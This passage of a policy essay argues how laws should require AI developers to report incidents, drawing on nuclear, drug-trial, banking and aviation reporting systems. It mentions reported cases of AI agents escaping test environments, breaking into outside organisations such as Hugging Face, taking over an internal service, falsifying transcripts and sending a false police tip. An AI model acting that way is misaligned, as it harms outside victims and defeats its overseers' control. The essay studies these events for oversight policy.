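4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has severe or catastrophic harm occurred, on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require cooperation across borders?
7. Has it caused irreversible harm with effects in other countries?
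8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

The events in the third criterion go straight to the top tier, even if nobody has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues justify this by three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the event and its consequences. Stolen weights are the clearest case. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer who sees the weights leave is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. A law that required a report only after the developer confirmed harm would therefore depend on something the developer is unlikely to observe.

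The researchers applied the criteria to ten real or alleged incidents. Five came out as "escalate":

- a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude Code
- a flood of sexualised deepfakes from xAI's Grok
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a cluster of Russian influence operations
- a related Russian effort to plant propaganda in the data that AI models learn from

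Two cases were classified as "alert", a middle tier for sharing information. In one, security researchers reached an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The remaining three incidents were classified as "discard". One was an alleged plot to use ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and another concerned military targeting. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria discard this case because AI did not cause the attack. By Arnold and Llerena's standard that looks like a mistake, since an alarm that works but leads to no action is a failure of a safety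 measure, and officials would learn a good deal from the case. The criteria in a reporting law should therefore include whether a developer's safeguard failed as well as whether a model caused harm.

The researchers tested their own criteria on incidents they had chosen, and they accept that other assessors might decide some cases differently. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm scored above level 3 in any single category of harm, although the severity criterion requires level 4. They passed because the assessors combined many smaller harms, so the result relied more on judgement than on the scale. All ten incidents were also fairly prominent, and nobody has shown how many trivial events would also meet the criteria.

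The study nonetheless offers workable rules for deciding when an event needs a full report. An event on the immediate list would need one from the start. Notices that share a root cause would lead to a single full report covering them all. A near miss would need a full report if other developers were likely to have the same weakness. Officials could also request a full report on an event, giving their reason in writing, to cover cases that no rule anticipated.

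Gomez and colleagues considered novelty among 27 possible factors and rejected it as insufficient by itself, because other criteria already captured the parts that mattered. This seems right for full reports. Unexpectedness is a good reason to send a brief notice, but a strange event that threatens nothing and reveals no shared weakness usually doesn't need a full report.

Numerical thresholds can also determine when a brief notice must become a full report. The EU's rules for financial firms, which the study treats as a model, use measures such as whether a computer failure affected more than 10% of users, lasted more than 24 hours or cost more than €100,000. An AI agency could similarly count outside systems reached, hours before detection or agents involved. It would have to guess the first thresholds and revise them.

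### Counts on a schedule

Some problems are ongoing, so a developer has no single event to put in a notice. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition and show that ordinary reporting triggers handle it badly. If the law counts it as an incident, it triggers a report every day and the reports become meaningless, but otherwise officials never hear about it.

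They recommend a method from finance, where firms expect a certain level of fraud and report when losses exceed it. Developers would send figures on a schedule, and an unusual rise would trigger a report. The developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's "risk factors" and the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic has measured overlap, but an official can't add them together or compare them.

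Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for a different reason, citing METR's argument that a fixed schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. They would also let companies aggregate and anonymise what they send, so that a company doesn't suffer for finding its own problems.

Aggregation hides some information from officials. A total of 40 containment failures across five developers could mean eight at each, or 36 at one and one at each of the others, which would call for very different responses. Combining events within a company loses less information than combining them across companies, so the agency should receive separate figures for each company and do any further combining itself before publication. California plans a similar arrangement, in which the state's emergency office will publish anonymised, aggregated reports of critical safety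 incidents every year from 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). There may be very little to aggregate under the present reporting trigger.

### How nuclear plants report

American nuclear plants have used both quick notices and full reports for decades. Sections 50.72 and 50.73 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations set out the system, described here as it stood in 2025.

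The operator of a plant first telephones the commission. The operator must call within one hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of some lesser events, such as an automatic emergency shutdown of the reactor, and within eight hours of others, such as serious degradation of a main safety barrier. None of these examples has to involve an injury or a release of radiation. The operator must call again if conditions worsen, and must report any plant behaviour it doesn't understand. It can withdraw the notification if later analysis shows that the event wasn't reportable.

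Where the rules require a written report, the operator has 60 days to submit it. The report covers what happened and when, the cause of each failure, the consequences for safety, the corrective steps and any similar events at the same plant. For some false activations of safety equipment, the operator may telephone instead of writing a report.

Several features would suit AI incident reporting. The triggers are conditions an engineer can observe. A mistaken first call has no serious consequences, so it is easier to call early. The 60-day limit runs from discovery, so an operator can't delay the report by leaving the matter unresolved.

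Under the nuclear rules, the commission in effect decides separately how fast and how much it needs to know about an event. Some events require a written report but no urgent call, such as a plant having operated outside the limits in its licence without anyone noticing at the time. Nobody needs to respond within hours, but other plants can learn from the cause. Such cases also complicate the idea that reports should have wide triggers if they take little work and narrow triggers if they take a lot.

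An AI law should probably do the same. Officials need a call within hours if agents are still moving through other companies' networks, even if the method of attack is familiar. If a developer discovers that its agents have been falsifying transcripts for months, officials can wait several weeks, but they need a careful account. A single scale that runs from slow, short reports to fast, long ones would not suit either case.

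The comparison is imperfect. Nuclear plants have written operating limits, which make departures easy to recognise, and AI developers mostly don't. The commission also keeps its own inspectors at the plants. In 2018 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the commission to abolish quick notifications for non-emergencies, partly because those inspectors would already know about the events. Governments have no such inspectors at AI companies, so a notice would often be the first they heard of an event.

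### When regulators get too many reports

The strongest evidence against wide triggers comes from drug trials. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016) describes an audit at the FDA office that handled cancer drugs. Reviewers judged only 22 of 160 randomly chosen expedited reports, about 14%, to be informative. The FDA had revised its definitions in 2010 partly to reduce uninformative reports, so clearer wording was evidently not enough.

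A single case often can't show whether a drug is to blame. When an elderly cancer patient in a trial has a heart attack, the drug may have caused it, or the patient may have had one anyway. Comparing heart attack rates between patients who took the drug and those who didn't would be far more useful. Likewise, one case of an AI agent ignoring an instruction is far less useful than a comparison of rates, which is a reason to collect counts of such events.

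Nobody could have picked out the 22 informative reports with certainty beforehand, so the audit doesn't show that the FDA should have received only those. In the invented example above, a 14% chance of mattering would exceed the 5% threshold for a notice but not the 22% threshold for a full report. If "informative" means roughly the same as "matters", the lesson is to shorten such reports rather than stop them.

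Banking shows how penalties can make the problem worse. American banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled a bank that faces fines for failing to report a transaction that later proves criminal. If the fines are high enough, the bank protects itself by reporting almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which transactions it really suspects.

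The evidence on how much of this banking data is wasted is mixed. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found in 2018 that a median of 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. In a 2020 Government Accountability Office study of six federal law enforcement agencies, about 72% of the staff surveyed had used such reports in their investigations over the previous few years. Both findings can be true, because an investigator may find a useful report in a database years later without contacting the bank. Investigators can do this only if their agency stores the reports in a form they can search.

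Unlike a bank's report, an AI incident report reflects badly on the company that files it. This gives AI developers a reason to stay silent, so heavy penalties for missed reports may be less likely to produce a flood of reports. But once a company has decided to report, its lawyers may prefer to report everything, since hundreds of trivial notices can help hide an embarrassing one. Charging a fee for each report, as Takáts suggests for banks, would be a poor idea for AI while underreporting is the bigger danger. A one-page limit and standard fields would be safer.

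The agency could also copy the FDA's audit. Each year it would draw a random sample of notices and judge how many contained anything useful. If it sampled 160 notices and found 14% useful, the true share would probably be between about 8% and 19%, which is precise enough to decide whether to narrow a trigger. An audit of notices alone would always favour narrowing, because it can't show what the agency missed. An outside evaluator should therefore also check a sample of events that developers chose not to report.

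### Six events, sorted

The table shows how a law with notices, full reports and scheduled counts would apply to real events from 2026 and to one hypothetical case, listed last.

| Event | Tier | Where regulators might differ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Full report | How soon the full report is due |
| Anthropic's models break into four organisations during tests | One full report on all four | Whether to require four separate reports |
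| OpenAI's agents take over an internal service, before the Hugging Face breach | Notice, then a full report after the next escape | Whether to require a full report at once |
| OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber | Notice, with the kind of evidence | Whether defenders need the full test results |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Notice | Whether to require any report |
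| A test machine is left online, but no agent uses the connection | No report; include it in a scheduled count | Whether a powerful model on the machine changes the answer |

The Hugging Face breach is the easiest incident to classify. A developer lost control of its agents, outsiders were harmed, and other developers run similar tests, so any reasonable estimate of the chance that the breach matters is far above 22%.

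Anthropic's four break-ins belong in one full report because they had the same cause, machines that were online when they should not have been. The pattern would be easier to see in one report than in four, and one would take less work. A regulator might still want four separate notices, since Anthropic discovered the January case weeks after the others and each victim needed a prompt warning.

I expect the most serious disagreement to be over the internal takeover. Nobody outside OpenAI was affected, and the company repaired what it had found. A regulator who thought such events were common and usually harmless would accept a brief notice, but one who gave weight to the unauthorised internet access in May would see a repeated failure and ask for a full report before testing resumed. Knowing what happened three days later makes the second view look wiser than it may have on 5 July.

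With Astra, nothing had gone wrong, so questions about causes and corrective steps would not apply. But a notice that a model had reached "Critical" would give a power company's security staff very little information they could use. A regulator with good technical staff would probably ask for the test results, while one without such staff might do better to send the notice straight to an agency that could repeat the tests.

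The police tip is close to the lower threshold. No investigator saw it, and the fix was probably simple. A regulator who put the chance that it mattered at 3% would leave it out. Another might put it at 10%, because a model made a false statement to the authorities without being asked and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice. Neither would lose much by being wrong, since a notice takes so little work.

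## Who receives the reports, and what protects those who file them

Even a good report is of little use if the office that receives it can't act on it. SB 53 sends incident reports to California's disaster agency, which mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. Arnold and Llerena consider who else should see a report by comparing the benefit of sharing it with the added burden. Once a developer has written the report, most of the work is done, so passing it to another official who can use it adds little burden, provided that it stays confidential.

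A developer that expects a prosecutor or a competitor to read its report will disclose less, or will not file at all if the rule leaves it any choice.

### What each reader can do

| Reader | Possible action | Most useful contents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Investigate, order repairs, seek penalties | Dates, staff decisions, earlier incidents |
| National security agency | Judge whether a hostile state could do the same, and warn likely targets | The method of attack and the model's abilities |
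| Other developers | Check their own systems for the same fault | The cause and the repair |
| Public, including outside researchers | Test the company's explanation and press for changes | A clear account of events, without dangerous details |

Few of the recipients need the whole report. Another developer can check its own test machines without knowing which company's failed, but a regulator can do almost nothing without the company's name.

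When an AI agent enters an organisation's systems, that organisation needs to be warned first. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into reportedly didn't know about it until the company told them. If the company had only filed a confidential report with a state office, they wouldn't have known to change their passwords. A reporting law should therefore require developers to warn victims directly, whatever they send to the government.

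Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to handle most serious national security cases, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. In October the White House gave its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, the job of designing a reporting process. But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, points out that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, isn't a member. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could have trouble dealing with the companies that run power, water and other critical infrastructure. Those companies would need to hear quickly about a new method of attack.

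Congress has so far relied on informal channels. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety whose members plan to assess the causes of incidents by calling their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. This may be quick, but the members will hear mostly from people who want to talk to them.

### What California can pass on

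SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain one through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may send a report to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity.

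The clause that permits this sharing covers incident reports and reports from employees, but it doesn't mention the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use that large developers also send the office. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of such assessments, since they are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security. A summary might describe a surprising advance in automated AI research, or deceptive behaviour that fell short of a reportable incident. They write that it would be much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

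The public will get the anonymised annual summaries that begin in 2027. If the July breach had been reportable, its entry might have recorded only one loss of control with no injuries, which would not have explained how the agents got out. There are also so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful would often reveal the company.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. This standard is high enough that an engineer at OpenAI who wanted to tell the state about the takeover of an internal service in early July couldn't have been sure of meeting it.

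### Exchange between governments

European officials may learn about an American incident before American officials do. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the European authorities of the Hugging Face breach but didn't have to report it to California.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries when necessary, provided those countries have agreed to a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to exchange information under this provision, and think the cost of setting up a system is small compared with the benefit. They also recommend closer exchange with the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff test models and can help other governments interpret a report.

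The term "regulatory authorities" may cause trouble because the United States has no general AI regulator, and the Super Intelligence Force is a group of advisers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would probably qualify, but as a consumer protection agency it isn't the natural recipient of a report about stolen weights.

Sharing reports between governments can also undermine promises made to companies. If an American agency promised not to penalise a developer over a report and then sent it to the European Commission, the promise wouldn't bind the Commission, which can fine the developer under the AI Act. Agreements to share reports therefore need to restrict how the recipient may use a report as well as who may see it.

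### The case for publication

Public discussion improved the investigation of the July breach. Within days, academics, policy specialists, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were examining the published facts and asking what was missing. Arnold and Llerena drew on those questions when they listed what a full report should answer. Most of the people asking work outside government, so a confidential notice to government would not have reached them.

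Outsiders have also found incidents. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public library of code, to suspend new registrations. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents because package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI says it is investigating. The link isn't proved, but the researchers could investigate only because the packages were public.

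Publication can also prompt other companies to look for their own failures, as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California, Anthropic might have had no reason to search.

Hoefer argues more broadly that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. There is no such record of the visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent, and press accounts still disagree about when the agents sent most of them.

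In July, outsiders were good at finding the right questions, but only people with access to the evidence could answer them. METR's investigators could correct the early explanation of the agents' motive only because they had read transcripts that the public has never seen.

### What should stay secret, and for how long

The agents left OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw. If OpenAI had described the flaw publicly before anyone repaired it, attackers could have used it against every other organisation running that software. Reports about biology are even more dangerous to publish, because no repair can make instructions for making a weapon safe.

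Companies also have legitimate secrets. A full account of what happened in July would describe how OpenAI trains agents to work in groups, which competitors would like to know. Arnold and Llerena accept that both worries are real.

These objections apply to particular details, though, and for different lengths of time. The agency could hold the full report and publish a shorter version in stages:

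- **Within days:** the date, the type of failure, whether outsiders were affected, and whether any harm is continuing
- **After the repair:** the flaw the agents used. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days before they publish, and a similar limit would keep a slow repair from hiding a flaw forever
- **After the final report:** the causes, the company's response and what remains unexplained
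- **Never:** working attack code, stolen credentials, and details that would help someone make a weapon

Trade secrets are harder to set rules for, because a company can put that label on almost anything embarrassing. The agency could require a written reason for each deletion and have its own staff or an outside auditor check that reason against the full text. Officials would still sometimes misjudge what is safe to release, because a skilled reader can work out a dangerous detail by combining several harmless ones.

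### Why liability discourages candour

A government may want incident reports to help everyone learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely achieve both, because the two aims require conflicting designs. Few people will report voluntarily to a regulator if they expect fines. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability.

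Suppose a developer finds that its agents entered another company's network and the victim hasn't noticed. Reporting the intrusion would cost the developer 10, with a fine of 6 and compensation of 4. If the developer stays quiet, there is a 20% chance that someone will expose the intrusion, which would cost it 30. Staying quiet therefore costs 6 on average, so a developer that considers only its own costs won't report.

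If the regulator promises to waive the fine for companies that come forward, reporting costs 4 and becomes cheaper than silence, and the victim still gets compensation. The regulator could instead raise the penalty for exposure to 60. Silence would then cost 12, so the company would report even without leniency. But harsher penalties work badly when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to make reporting cheaper without leniency. With the original penalty of 30, silence would cost only 1.5, so even waiving the fine wouldn't be enough. Both approaches, like the incentive to search for failures, depend on a reasonable chance of exposure.

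Recent events have given companies' lawyers reasons for caution. California's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own count of how often it lost control of its agents, which OpenAI had given the Attorney General's office. The Attorney General was entitled to use the figure, but other developers will notice that it ended up in a lawsuit. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, it could expose developers of AI agents and the businesses that use them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

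### How aviation protects people who report

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces safety rules, while NASA runs a separate Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and they can issue an alert if a report reveals a hazard.

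Reports to NASA are confidential but not anonymous. NASA can initially identify the sender, so its analysts can call with questions, and it then returns the identifying part of the form to the sender. The FAA may not use a report in an enforcement case against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

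The system also provides a limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record that the violation happened, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
3. The FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years.
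4. The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake has a strong reason to report it promptly, while one who enters it deliberately gains nothing by reporting.

Aviation also collects reports from many kinds of people. Wei and Heim count at least eight separate voluntary programmes at the FAA, for groups such as dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. Having several sources makes the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife more complete. By one estimate, the FAA receives reports of about 91% of these collisions. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the database and added information to another 7% that someone else had already reported. An AI agency could also accept reports from employees, evaluators and victims, so that it depends less on the developer's account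 of an incident.

Some of these protections won't transfer to AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but readers would still recognise OpenAI in an account of the July breach if its name were removed. The immunity also protects individuals who fear for their licences, whereas an AI developer is a company that fears lawsuits and lost customers.

The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer model. An airline can avoid a civil penalty by disclosing an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stopping the violation at once and making a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The report names the airline, which is protected by the agency's promise not to impose a penalty rather than by anonymity.

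In a September brief, GovAI proposes that governments pilot safe harbours, rules that protect a company from some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. A pilot is sensible because nobody knows how AI developers would respond. An agency could offer protection for one year, for failures that stayed inside the developer's network, and have outside evaluators check a sample of transcripts before and after. If developers reported a larger share of the failures the evaluators found, the protection would be worth keeping. More reports alone would be weaker evidence, since the number of failures might have risen too.

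### The Super Intelligence Force changes its approach

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, President Trump's task force began by telling developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic, the first company to receive such a warning, had itself reported the episode to the government, though well after the event.

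The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end in February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the group's vice chairs, took on the reporting system, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The group didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

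Two days later the chair, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, said mandatory reporting was under consideration. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". In the same interview he asked for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the companies. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety at this stage.

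The group's membership makes it harder for developers to be candid. One of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and his agency had begun preparing for possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. Developers would be disclosing information to someone who might sue them. In aviation, reports go to NASA to avoid this conflict.

By November the emphasis had moved from penalties to incentives. The task force met on 12 November. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that it had urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). The reasoning was that agencies' existing standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

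Accounts of the meeting disagree about whom this would protect:

| Account | Who would benefit |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg, through Shorouk News | AI companies, so that they report serious security incidents |
| Reuters, in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* | Operators of critical infrastructure that disclose weaknesses and attacks |
| Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* | Companies whose defences an AI-driven attack overwhelms |
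| Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* | AI companies whose models carry out the attacks |

Leniency for a hospital that loses data to an AI-driven attack is fairly easy to defend if its precautions were reasonable until recently. But leniency for the developer of the attacking model would protect the company best placed to prevent the attack. The narrower reading has somewhat better support, because Reuters relied on a statement from a named government's spokesperson and Bloomberg relied on an anonymous official. Nobody outside the meeting can confirm which reading is correct without a published text.

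In November, Michael also reported progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The task force met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed, including external auditors by the end of December and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. It does not mention a reporting protocol.

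The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks and exchange information about digital threats. As of mid-November, it was due to expire in December. If Congress let this statutory protection lapse, companies would have reason to doubt an informal promise of leniency.

### Does immunity let companies off?

A company that faces no penalty for a failure has less reason to prevent it. In the invented example, suppose a precaution would cut the chance of an incident by 30 percentage points. Without a safe harbour, an incident costs the developer 6 on average, so the precaution saves it 1.8. With the fine waived, an incident costs 4 and the precaution saves only 1.2. A developer would pay 1.5 for the precaution in the first case but not the second, so the safe harbour that produces a report also makes the incident more likely.

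Broad immunity could also leave victims to pay for damage that someone else's agent caused. And a company might ignore a failure for months, then report it mainly to gain protection.

A law can protect those who file reports without giving them full immunity for the incidents. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a US federal law, nobody can use a report as evidence in court, but a regulator or victim who proves the same facts from server logs can still bring a case. An AI law could combine this rule with the conditions used in aviation reporting. It would waive fines but still let victims seek compensation, and the waiver would not cover deliberate or reckless conduct, late reports, or failures that the developer hadn't repaired.

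The reported November advice has a time limit, but published accounts of it don't describe any requirement that a company file a report to benefit. If agencies stop enforcing for a year, a company that reports nothing gets the same leniency as one that reports. The advice also wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't affect California's suit against OpenAI.

If aviation's conditions had applied last summer, OpenAI could have gained protection for only one of its two failures. The takeover of the internal service harmed no one outside the company, which found it on 5 July, so a notice filed by 15 July would have been protected. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified because it caused harm outside the company, the closest equivalent to an aviation accident.

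The hardest question is whether the first notice can be used as evidence after the second failure. Hugging Face's lawyers would want to use it to prove that OpenAI knew its containment was weak when it restarted the tests on 7 July. Allowing this will make developers hesitate to file such notices, but forbidding it will deprive victims of some of the best evidence of carelessness. One compromise would be to protect a notice only in cases about the event it describes, and to let a court see it in a later case if the developer resumed the same activity before completing the repair it had promised.
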